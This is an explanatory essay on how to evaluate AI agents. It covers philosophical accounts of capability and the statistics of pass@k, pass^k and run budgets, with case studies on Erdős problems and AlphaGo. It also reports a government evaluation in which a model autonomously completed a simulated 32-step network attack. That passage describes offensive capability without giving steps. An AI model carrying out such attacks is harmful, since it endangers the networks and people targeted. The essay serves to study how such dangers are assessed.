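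A test environment can reliably help an agent in ways that other environments don't. Suppose that saving any file in the test environment reloads the settings, which fixes a certain type of bug. An agent that responds to every such bug by rewriting some function will succeed reliably, so by Shepherd's standard it has control in that environment. It lacks control on a customer's computer where saving a file doesn't reload the settings. A claim that the agent can fix the bug is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environment.

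For a single run, Shepherd advises starting from the agent's actual circumstances and including every relevant factor in the set. A tester can take this too far by restoring the same files and fixing every random choice the software makes. The agent will then produce the same trajectory each time, and even the luckiest successful run will have a success rate of 100%. The tester therefore has to let something vary, but can't determine what from the facts about the run.

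### Capability as success when trying

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) ask what people are claiming when they say that a model can do something. One success is clearly not enough to support the claim. They imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each token, or fragment of text, at random. UNIFORM could by chance produce any answer that a language model might give, but it would be odd to credit it with the language model's capabilities.

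Reliable success isn't enough either. Their human example is Kevin, who correctly sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorized these vases' labels, or he may be sorting by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. They also report a real case of the second kind. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that the language model BERT owed much of its high score on tests of logical inference to shortcuts, such as treating a conclusion as following from the premises if it shared enough words with them. The model did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

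Harding and Sharadin therefore add the condition that the model must be trying: it has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model is "trying" if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, which requires no will or effort. One way to test this is to change the input. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". If it answers "57" because the prompt told it to say 57 whatever the question, it will still answer "57" when 23 becomes 24.

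The tester discards the outputs that were not attempts. Suppose a model gets 58 sums out of 100 right. On 40 of the 100 it was doing something else, such as repeating a number from the prompt, and 4 of those answers were right by coincidence. The model succeeded on 54 of the remaining 60 attempts, so the relevant rate is 90% instead of 58%. Harding and Sharadin warn that this rate is less trustworthy if the model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

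Like Shepherd, they treat one success as evidence about other cases, but they are more permissive about the circumstances. The prompt, the sampling settings and the harness all count as background conditions, and the model needs only one favorable combination. The second coding agent's six successes and fourteen failures therefore don't settle whether the model inside it can fix the bug. That depends on whether some combination, perhaps one with a better prompt, makes it reliable. A prompt that contains the answer doesn't count, because a model that copies it isn't trying to do the task.

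*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance across a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time with one prompt and 10% of the time with each of nine others. Harding and Sharadin could credit it with the capability because of the one good prompt. But its average is 18%, so with a baseline of 20% the capability would not count as present under the averaging definition. It could at most be "latent", the paper's term for a capability that prompting or steering can bring out. The best prompt probably matters more when assessing dangerous uses, and the average when customers write their own prompts.

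Other recent definitions also look beyond the single run. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar test items and calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a minimum success probability to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses". A threshold alone can't separate them, because Mike's dice and a memorized answer would pass almost any threshold, while an agent that succeeds 30% of the time might owe every success to skill.

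### Succeeding without knowing it

An agent can also succeed through skill without knowing it. In Davidson's essay *Intending* (1978), a man presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. Davidson holds that if the man is producing ten legible copies, he is doing it intentionally.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) supports the opposite verdict. She holds that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. If someone asks why you are doing something and you truthfully answer that you weren't aware of it, you weren't doing it intentionally under that description. The same act can be intentional under another description. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar acts intentionally only under the first description. On a strict reading, the copier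 intentionally presses hard but doesn't intentionally make ten copies. Michael Thompson has replied on Anscombe's behalf that an ordinary copier would look at the last sheet and write it out again if it was blank, so he does know what he is in the middle of doing. Only a copier with a single attempt and no chance to check would lack this knowledge.

Sosa's *Judgment and Agency* (2015) distinguishes two levels of credit. In one example, a basketball player moves away from the basket until she can't tell whether she is still close enough to shoot reliably. If she scores through skill from there, the shot is apt. It is fully apt only if she also judges competently that she would succeed through skill, and lets this judgment guide the shot.

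Suppose a coding agent correctly diagnoses and repairs the date bug, but the test tool crashes and the agent never learns that the repair worked. On Davidson's view, it still gets credit for fixing the bug, if it can act intentionally at all. On the strict reading of Anscombe, it intentionally changed the function but didn't intentionally fix the bug. On Sosa's view, the repair is apt, and it is fully apt if the agent competently judged that its skill would bring success and was guided by that judgment, even though it never learned the outcome. An agent that guesses wildly and then sees the tests pass knows that it has succeeded, but its success isn't even apt.

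A strict awareness requirement would deny people credit for much of what they do well. In an example Shepherd takes from Mele, Mele e-mails his daughter to make her laugh. When she opens the message and laughs, he has made her laugh intentionally, although he doesn't know it is happening. Shepherd's own example is Dan, a sprinter who reliably runs 100 meters in under ten seconds but whose coach never tells him his times. Shepherd says that Dan intentionally runs the distance in under ten seconds. This is debatable, since Dan intends only to run fast, but he is clearly capable of it.

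False beliefs can even help an agent succeed. Shepherd's high jumper Harriet always sees the bar as higher than it is, so she jumps harder and clears it more often than she otherwise would. These cases suggest that awareness of success is better treated as a separate ability than as a condition for having the ability to succeed. That awareness can still matter a great deal in practice, because if an agent repairs the bug but reports that it failed, someone may waste a day repairing it again.

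### AlphaGo's victory

In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Kieval, in *Artificial achievements*, argues that this victory was AlphaGo's own achievement. He relies on Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015), which holds that an achievement requires a difficult process that competently causes a product. Kieval also points out that systems like AlphaGo often succeed by novel and insightful methods that even their designers can't understand, which makes it harder to give the designers all the credit.

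Bradford's idea of competence may be an obstacle to crediting AlphaGo with winning because, as Shepherd reports it, she requires a person to have enough justified true beliefs about how the activity is causing the result. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations and estimated who would win from them, but it is disputable whether that amounts to belief. Shepherd also argues that the requirement doesn't rule out flukes, since a belief can cause a result deviantly, as it could in the climber's case. For an evaluator, it therefore matters more whether AlphaGo's way of choosing moves explains why it won, which it clearly does.

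Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise distinctively human capacities. Kieval raises the difficulty that AlphaGo's victory may then be an achievement without value. That would matter for praise, but the victory would be just as good evidence of what AlphaGo could do.

The case partly supports the episode view, because AlphaGo gets credit for this particular victory and kept that credit despite losing the fourth game. But the reason to deny that the victory was a fluke is that AlphaGo would also have found strong replies if Lee had played differently, which is a claim about games nobody played. Each game required a long series of good moves against a strong opponent, so the match tested AlphaGo's policy in many different positions, whereas a one-line bug fix tests an agent's policy much less.

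In each of the four runs in the grid below, a coding agent removes the date bug and the tester's final check passes, so all four get the same episode-level score.

| | Aware of its success | Unaware of its success |
|---|---|---|
| Skillful | The agent traces the bug to its cause, repairs it, runs the tests and correctly reports that they pass. | The agent makes the same repair by the same method, but the test tool crashes and it reports that the bug is probably still there. |
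| Lucky | The agent can't find the cause, changes one setting at random, sees the tests pass and correctly reports that the bug is gone. | The agent gives up and tidies some files before it stops. This happens to clear the outdated settings, and it reports that it failed. |

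## What each design estimates, and how many runs it needs

A benchmark would add all four runs in the grid to its average as successes. The average can't separate skill from luck in any one of them, but it does describe the policy. If r(τᵢ) is the return of the i-th run, the average

(r(τ₁) + r(τ₂) + … + r(τₙ)) / n

estimates the policy's expected return, E[r(τ)]. The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be neither too high nor too low on average if testers repeated the whole test many times. Its standard error, or typical distance from the true value, shrinks with the square root of n. For a score of 1 or 0 with success probability p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The coding agent that fixed the bug in six of twenty runs therefore has an estimated success rate of 30%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

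When a leaderboard gives each task one run and publishes the percentage solved, that percentage is therefore already a policy-level claim. Much of the dispute about episodes and policies is about whether this average summarizes the policy well enough.

### Two agents with the same average

An agent has a different chance of success on each task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe a benchmark score as the result of two random draws. The tester draws a task from some population of tasks, which fixes the agent's success probability p, and then draws a run, which succeeds with probability p. The three common measures summarize the distribution of p in different ways. If the runs of a task are independent and E is the average over tasks,

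pass@1 = E[p]

pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

pass^k = E[pᵏ]

Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where a program can test every attempt and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where many customers bring the same problem and the agent should solve it every time.

Suppose agent A has a 60% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. For agent A, the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed is 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.999. For agent B, both chances are 0.6 for a randomly chosen task, regardless of the number of runs.

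| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| pass@8 | 0.999 | 0.6 |
| pass^8 | 0.017 | 0.6 |

Agent A is far better for someone who can check each attempt and try again. Otherwise, Agent B is far better, especially if the user can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else.

These two agents are also the extreme cases. An agent with a pass@1 of 0.6 can have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.017 to 0.6, and a pass@8 anywhere from 0.6 to 0.999. Real agents fall in between. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of their retail tasks in a single run and had a pass^8 of about 25%, whereas an agent of type A with the same average would have scored 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

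Milletarì and Kundu recommend calculating pass^k for each task and then averaging the results. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, notes that pass^k equals the single-run success rate to the power k if runs are independent, but this holds for one task at a time. Raising the benchmark's average to the k-th power to avoid repeated runs treats every agent as if it were agent A. It would give agent B a pass^8 of 0.017 instead of 0.6.

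With one run per task, the two agents would be indistinguishable, because each would pass about 60% of the tasks. A second run of each task would reveal the difference. Agent B would again pass every task it passed the first time, while agent A would again pass only about 60% of the tasks it passed the first time.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. Yao and colleagues give unbiased estimates for each task, which testers then average over tasks:

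pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass^k is the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs and the tester wants to estimate pass^2. Three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 3/6 = 0.50.

Raising the observed success rate to the power k makes the agent look more consistent than the evidence warrants. With three successes in four runs and k = 2, it gives (3/4)² = 0.5625. The guide *Pass@k vs Pass^k* presents this as the formula for pass^k, although it uses the unbiased formula for pass@k. The calculation is equivalent to drawing from the four runs with replacement, so four of the sixteen ordered pairs it counts pair a run with itself. When that run is a success, the pair automatically counts as two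 successes.

A smaller example shows that the plug-in formula (c/n)² is biased. If an agent has p = 0.5, its true pass^2 is 0.25. When the tester runs it twice, both runs succeed with probability 0.25, exactly one succeeds with probability 0.5, and neither succeeds with probability 0.25. The plug-in formula gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, so its expected value is 0.375. The unbiased formula gives 1, 0 and 0, so its expected value is 0.25, which matches the true pass^2.

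For pass@k, the same shortcut gives 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, which is biased low. *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025) explains why and credits the point to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues at OpenAI. A tester who uses plug-in formulas for both measures will therefore understate how much retries help and overstate how reliable the agent is.

The bias is largest when n is close to k. An agent that succeeds in seven of eight runs gets a plug-in pass^8 of (7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.34 and an unbiased estimate of 0. That zero is nearly worthless as a judgment about one task, because an agent with p = 0.9 would fail at least once in eight runs more than half the time. The unbiased formula becomes useful when testers average it over many tasks or run each task more than k times. It needs at least k runs per task.

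All of these formulas assume independent runs. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but the test server is down one morning in ten, so the agent's success rate is 90%. If its runs were independent, all twenty out of twenty would succeed about 12% of the time. If the tester does all twenty in one morning, they all succeed 90% of the time and all fail the other 10%. Testers can't remove every shared cause, but they can stop runs from affecting each other. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives every run a fresh copy of the task's files. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) runs 507 office and customer-service tasks twenty times each and resets the database before every attempt. It warns that pass@k becomes unreliable if attempts share records or side effects.

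### Dividing a budget of runs

Suppose a tester can afford 1,000 runs. They could try 1,000 tasks once each or 50 tasks twenty times each. The better choice depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between tasks and how much from chance within a task. With N tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(V_between + V_within / R) / N

where V_between is the variance of p across tasks and V_within is the average of p(1 − p). If both equal 0.12, the standard errors are:

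1,000 tasks, one run each: √((0.12 + 0.12) / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 points

50 tasks, twenty runs each: √((0.12 + 0.006) / 50) ≈ 5.0 points

The repeats almost eliminate the chance variation within each task, but the test still covers only 50 tasks, and another 50 might have been easier or harder. One run per task is therefore the best use of a fixed number of runs for estimating pass@1 on new tasks. But that design can't estimate pass^k for any k above 1, so a tester who wants to measure reliability has to accept a less precise estimate of pass@1 or do more runs.

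Treating the 1,000 runs of the 50 tasks as 1,000 independent results would give a standard error of about 1.5 points, less than a third of the correct figure. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of this mistake with 16 language models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. For claims about new problems, intervals calculated as if every run were independent were typically about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

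The same pooled intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been for claims about those 99 problems alone. If only the benchmark matters, there is no uncertainty about other tasks, and the variance is V_within / (NR). In the example with 1,000 runs, either design would then have a standard error of about 1.1 points. A company that wants an agent for fifty particular jobs can test those fifty and ignore the variation between tasks, but that variation matters for a claim that an agent is good at office work in general.

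Repeating runs can reduce the variance of a score by a factor of at most 1 + V_within / V_between. If the two variances are equal, the factor is 2, so even infinitely many repeats would narrow the interval by only 29%. Zhou and colleagues found a median factor of 1.34, which corresponds to a 14% narrower interval, because the average model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Their models wrote each solution in one go, and results may vary more between runs on longer tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a coding-agent benchmark five times with a model chosen for its middling ability, and 16 of the 32 test cases had mixed results.

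New tasks also cost money to write and check. Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise design for a given budget uses about

R* = √((V_within / V_between) × (cost of a task / cost of a run))

runs per task. If the variances are equal and a new task costs as much as 25 runs, the best number is five. With a budget worth 3,000 runs, a tester could afford 115 tasks run once, with a standard error of 4.6 points, 100 tasks run five times, with 3.8 points, or 66 tasks run twenty times, with 4.4 points. The differences are small enough that a rough guess at the costs will do. Zhou and colleagues think the stronger reason to repeat runs is that otherwise nobody can separate the two variances, and they recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task.

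Adding tasks won't reduce uncertainty that comes from another source, such as the harness. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied 22 agent benchmarks in which models worked through different harnesses. They scored the reliability of each benchmark's rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking would stay the same if the other test conditions changed. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its harness, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because a model that did well in one harness often did worse in another.

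With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on a single benchmark can't exceed

V_model / (V_model + V_match / h)

where V_model is the variance between models, V_match is the variance in how well particular models suit particular harnesses, and h is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal and the benchmark uses two harnesses, the limit is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Two more harnesses would raise it to 0.8. Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many extra tasks would improve the existing model rankings by less than 0.1. Whether a match between model and harness counts as error depends on the claim. For a customer choosing a finished product it is part of what they are buying.

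### Comparing conditions

Testers who vary the task need enough runs under each condition, and if the total is fixed, every condition they add leaves fewer runs for the others. Gupta treats pass^k as a surface that depends on how much the testers rephrase the instructions and how often they make tools fail. The experiment ran each model 480 times, covering 20 tasks, three levels of rephrasing, two levels of tool failure and two types of agent, with two runs of each combination. One model's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heaviest rephrasing. Each rate comes from 160 runs, so the difference has a standard error of about 3 points on those tasks, and the fall is probably real. But two runs of each combination are enough to estimate only pass^1 and pass^2, which leaves most of the surface unmeasured.

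Comparing the same tasks under both conditions removes much of the noise, because a hard task is hard in both. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses two tests of this kind. McNemar's test looks only at tasks that changed between passing every run and not doing so. If b tasks became fully reliable and d tasks stopped being so, the statistic is

(b − d)² / (b + d)

Suppose a new prompt makes 30 tasks fully reliable, while 12 others stop being fully reliable. The statistic is 18² / 42 ≈ 7.7, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. This test does not count an improvement from one success in three runs to two, because neither result is fully reliable. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task, so it can detect such gains.

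### Failures too rare to see

The coding agent that fixed the bug twenty times out of twenty has an estimated success rate of 100%, and the usual formula gives this estimate a standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a zero standard error here doesn't establish that the true probability is exactly 1. If the agent's failure rate is q, it gets through n runs without failing with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results don't rule out at the usual level of confidence:

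q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent succeeds in all n runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n. For n = 20, the exact bound is 13.9%. An agent with that failure rate would succeed eight times in a row only about 30% of the time, so a perfect record over twenty runs is compatible with a pass^8 of 0.3. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs if one of them fails. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure.

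The formula also applies to successes. If an agent fails all of a hundred runs, its chance of success could still be almost 3%. At that rate, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand tries. This matters most for dangerous abilities, where one success may be enough to do harm.

A perfect record over many tasks bounds the average failure rate more tightly than the failure rate on any one task. Suppose an agent attempts each of 50 tasks 20 times and never fails. Its average failure rate on those tasks is probably below 0.3%, but its failure rate on one particular task could still be close to 14%. If the tester drew the 50 tasks at random from a larger population, the agent could still fail every time on up to about 6% of the tasks in that population.

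In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief about the success rate, updates it with the results and reports a range of plausible values. If the tester at first considers every success rate equally likely, twenty successes in twenty runs give an estimated success rate of 21/22, or about 95%, and a 5% chance that the failure rate is above 13%. This avoids the absurd standard error of zero, but the bound is nearly the same as before because the data are too few for the method to make much difference.

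### Linked sequences

In a linked sequence, the tasks depend on each other by design. Counting them as independent runs would exaggerate the evidence, and averaging them hides how the agent's performance changes. Suppose an agent does ten linked tasks and succeeds on each with probability 0.9 as long as nothing has gone wrong. After its first failure, the damage lowers its chance on every later task to 0.3. Its chance of success at position j is then

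0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9ʲ⁻¹

which falls from 90% on the first task to 69% on the fifth and 53% on the tenth. The average is 69%. An agent with a constant 69% chance would get the same average, and so might an agent that starts badly and improves as its notes accumulate. Only the scores at each position distinguish them. The chance of completing the entire sequence without a failure also differs greatly. It is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for the agent whose mistakes spread, and about 2.5% for the agent with the constant chance.

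The sample size here is the number of sequences. Twenty sequences of ten tasks produce 200 verdicts, but only 20 of those are for the tenth position, so the standard error there is about 11 percentage points.

Scores can fall because the later tasks are harder, so a falling score doesn't prove that early mistakes caused later ones. Testers can check this by running the tenth task alone from a clean state, or by changing the order of the tasks where the job allows it. If the agent completes the tenth task 90% of the time from a clean state but 53% of the time at the end of a sequence, the task's difficulty can't explain the difference.

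### Variation between training runs

When researchers evaluate a training algorithm, each trained policy is only one sample of what the algorithm produces. Retraining the same network with a different random seed changes its starting weights and the random events in training, and can produce a much better or worse policy. The algorithm's performance is the expected return averaged over both training runs and episodes.

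The variance has the same form as before, with training runs in place of tasks. Suppose the success rates of policies from different seeds have a standard deviation of 10 points, and single episodes have one of 50 points. Five training runs with 100 test episodes each give a standard error of

√((10² + 50²/100) / 5) = 5 points

Testing each policy for 10,000 episodes would reduce this only to 4.5 points. Twenty training runs with 25 episodes each would reduce it to 3.2 points without adding test episodes, though training usually takes far more compute than testing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) made an influential case that researchers were comparing algorithms on too few training runs without reporting the uncertainty.

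A single training run also produces many policies, because each update changes the network. Researchers usually report either the last policy or the best of those they tested at intervals. Echevarrieta and colleagues emphasize that performance can rise and fall repeatedly during training, and their experiments show that a policy chosen in either way can perform considerably worse than the best policy of the run.

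Choosing the policy with the highest test score and reporting that score can also overstate how good the policy is. Suppose ten saved policies all have a true success rate of 60%, and the researchers test each one in twenty episodes. The best of the ten will score about 77% on average, by luck. The researchers can avoid this by testing the chosen policy again on new episodes and reporting only that result.

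Most people who test language-model agents receive a single trained model and can't retrain it. Their results can show how that model performs, but not whether the training method would produce an equally good one again.

### Matching the design to the question

The minimums below are what each estimate needs to exist at all, along with some larger numbers that make it reasonably precise.

| Question | Design | Quantity estimated | Minimum runs |
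|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent succeed on tasks of this kind? | Many different tasks, one run each | pass@1 | One per task; about 1,000 tasks for a standard error of 1.5 points |
| How often does it succeed on this task? | Repeats from the same reset | p | Two for any sign of variation; 100 for a standard error of 5 points or less |
| Will at least one of k attempts succeed? | Repeats of each task | pass@k | k per task |
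| Will all k attempts succeed? | Repeats of each task | pass^k | k per task, and preferably more |
| Is its failure rate below 1%? | Repeats, counting failures | An upper bound on the failure rate | 299 without a failure, or 473 with one |
| Does it cope with new wording or broken tools? | The same tasks repeated under each condition | pass^k for each condition | k per task and condition |
| Does it hold up over a linked sequence? | Whole sequences, each from a fresh start | Success at each position and the chance of completing everything | Two sequences for any sign of variation; 100 for a standard error of 5 points or less at each position |
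| Does this training algorithm produce good agents? | Several training runs, each tested on new episodes | Expected return averaged over training runs | Two training runs for any sign of variation; 20 or more if policies differ widely |

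## Single runs as evidence of capability

Answering nearly every question in that table requires estimating a rate, which takes many runs, but a single success is enough to settle some claims. If one AI system solves an important open problem in mathematics, that shows AI can do so. *About FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, accordingly describes AI's recent contributions to mathematics as an "existence proof".

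A single success shows that an agent can do a task only if the grader is strict enough, and the grader has to be stricter when there are more attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts one failed run in a hundred. An agent that can't do the task has a 1% chance of being marked successful on one attempt, but a 63% chance of at least one false success over a hundred attempts. The same error would raise its average score by only one percentage point.

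### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has the strictest check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogs the many hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that Bloom had picked from the 652 problems still open. He chose conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

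A program called Comparator decided whether a solution counted. It checked that the agent had proved exactly the statement the testers wrote, using only the standard assumptions, and then reran the proof through Lean's core. A solution is therefore very unlikely to pass by luck, but the testers' statement could still differ from what Erdős meant. In an earlier project by other researchers, an agent settled one Erdős problem under two readings of the word "density", but the problem is still open under a third.

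Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931, shows that a result can matter even when the attempt that produced it is scored as a failure. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n such numbers, the largest can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 8/16 for the first set and 7/16 for the second, and mathematicians had reduced it to about 0.22 with larger sets. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. Adamczewski and Bloom scored the attempt as a failure because the disproof cost $405, which was over the limit.

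They also made many further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Across all attempts, it solved five of the problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
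| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) excludes these attempts from the benchmark score but reports them because a solution is mathematically interesting regardless of how it was obtained. The episode view is most convincing here, since a mathematician who wants to use the theorem in problem 548 doesn't need Astra to prove it again, and the two failed attempts don't matter to her.

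The five rows differ a great deal in how well they describe Astra. It seems to solve problem 74 dependably, although six successes in six attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. On problem 548, Astra failed in the benchmark run after spending about $550 (the testers' software had undercounted Astra's prices), but succeeded in another attempt for $363. A bigger budget therefore can't explain the success, which must have come from chance or a change in the setup.

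Two solutions in 68 attempts put Astra's success rate on problems like these between about 0.4% and 10%. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000 on average, but spending another $10,000 won't necessarily produce another theorem. The whole set of attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and the extra spending added only two theorems that the benchmark run hadn't produced. The testers also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems without solving any.

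Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model might find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. Other solvers may also succeed where the tested models failed, so the four scores of 0% did not show that such problems were beyond AI. Within two months of those scores, by October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page.

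### Why a safety assessor looks at the best run

Assessors of dangerous abilities want to know what a model could do for someone who misuses it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that ends with control of the entire network. The Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

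The model completed an average of 22 steps across ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The Institute concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. An assessor who saw only the average might have concluded that the model stops about two-thirds of the way through.

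The best run matters here because an attacker can ignore the failures. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But even at 7%, an attacker with ten tries would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The exact rate within that range therefore matters little to an assessor who wants to know whether the danger exists.

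This reasoning assumes that attackers can fail and try again. In the simulation they can, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the staff and end the attacker's access, in which case the success rate on the first try matters much more. Attackers with many possible targets are less constrained, since they can move on to another. The Institute says it can't be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system, and the three completions don't help answer that question.

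In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the AI Security Institute's second simulation, which involves industrial control equipment. In May, the Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The April failure was a poor guide to what was possible a month later. It was also weak evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Token budgets also limit what a failure can show. The Institute stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and the model was still making more progress with more tokens up to that limit.

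The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for both the earlier version and GPT-5.5. These counts are weak evidence that Mythos Preview became more reliable between April and May. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time by chance. The newer version may well be better, particularly given its success on the second simulation, but ten runs are far too few to measure the improvement, even though they were enough to show that the attack was possible.

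### A disputed discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Claude agents searched DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours selecting 3,500 of these enzymes, which Anthropic then narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a long series of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for one enzyme, an arrangement like the one behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

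It is unclear how many attempts this was. The agents divided up one search, so the 949 that didn't spot the repeats hardly count as 949 failures. To calculate a success rate, a reader would need to know how many whole searches Anthropic ran and how many found nothing of interest.

The check is also much weaker than in mathematics. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats produce large amounts of RNA when the virus infects bacteria. This suggests that the repeats have a function, but nobody yet knows what it is, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper that had already described part of the system: such an enzyme in one virus and a stretch of DNA next to it that codes for no protein.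 Anthropic claims that Claude recognized the repeats and linked them to the enzyme and a third component.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, he says that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years and found the repeats more than a year earlier. He had also shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript with Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his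 work.

Whether Mestre found the repeats first matters for scientific credit, but it matters less for judging Claude's capability. If Claude found them by examining the DNA, it did something that had taken an expert group years, and this would be just as impressive if that group had done it first. If Claude had learned about the repeats from Mestre's drafts, its success would show much less. Yoon and colleagues offer evidence that Claude found them in the DNA. In their records, Claude notices the repeats directly in the sequences, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But reading about a pattern also makes it easier to notice, so the records might look much the same if Claude had read the drafts.

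Repeated runs could help settle this. Testers could invent patterns that nobody has described, hide them in a large DNA database, and count how often the agents flag them. This would show whether Claude can find such things without having read about them, which is the more important question about its capability. It wouldn't prove how Claude found this particular system.

### What a report of one success should disclose

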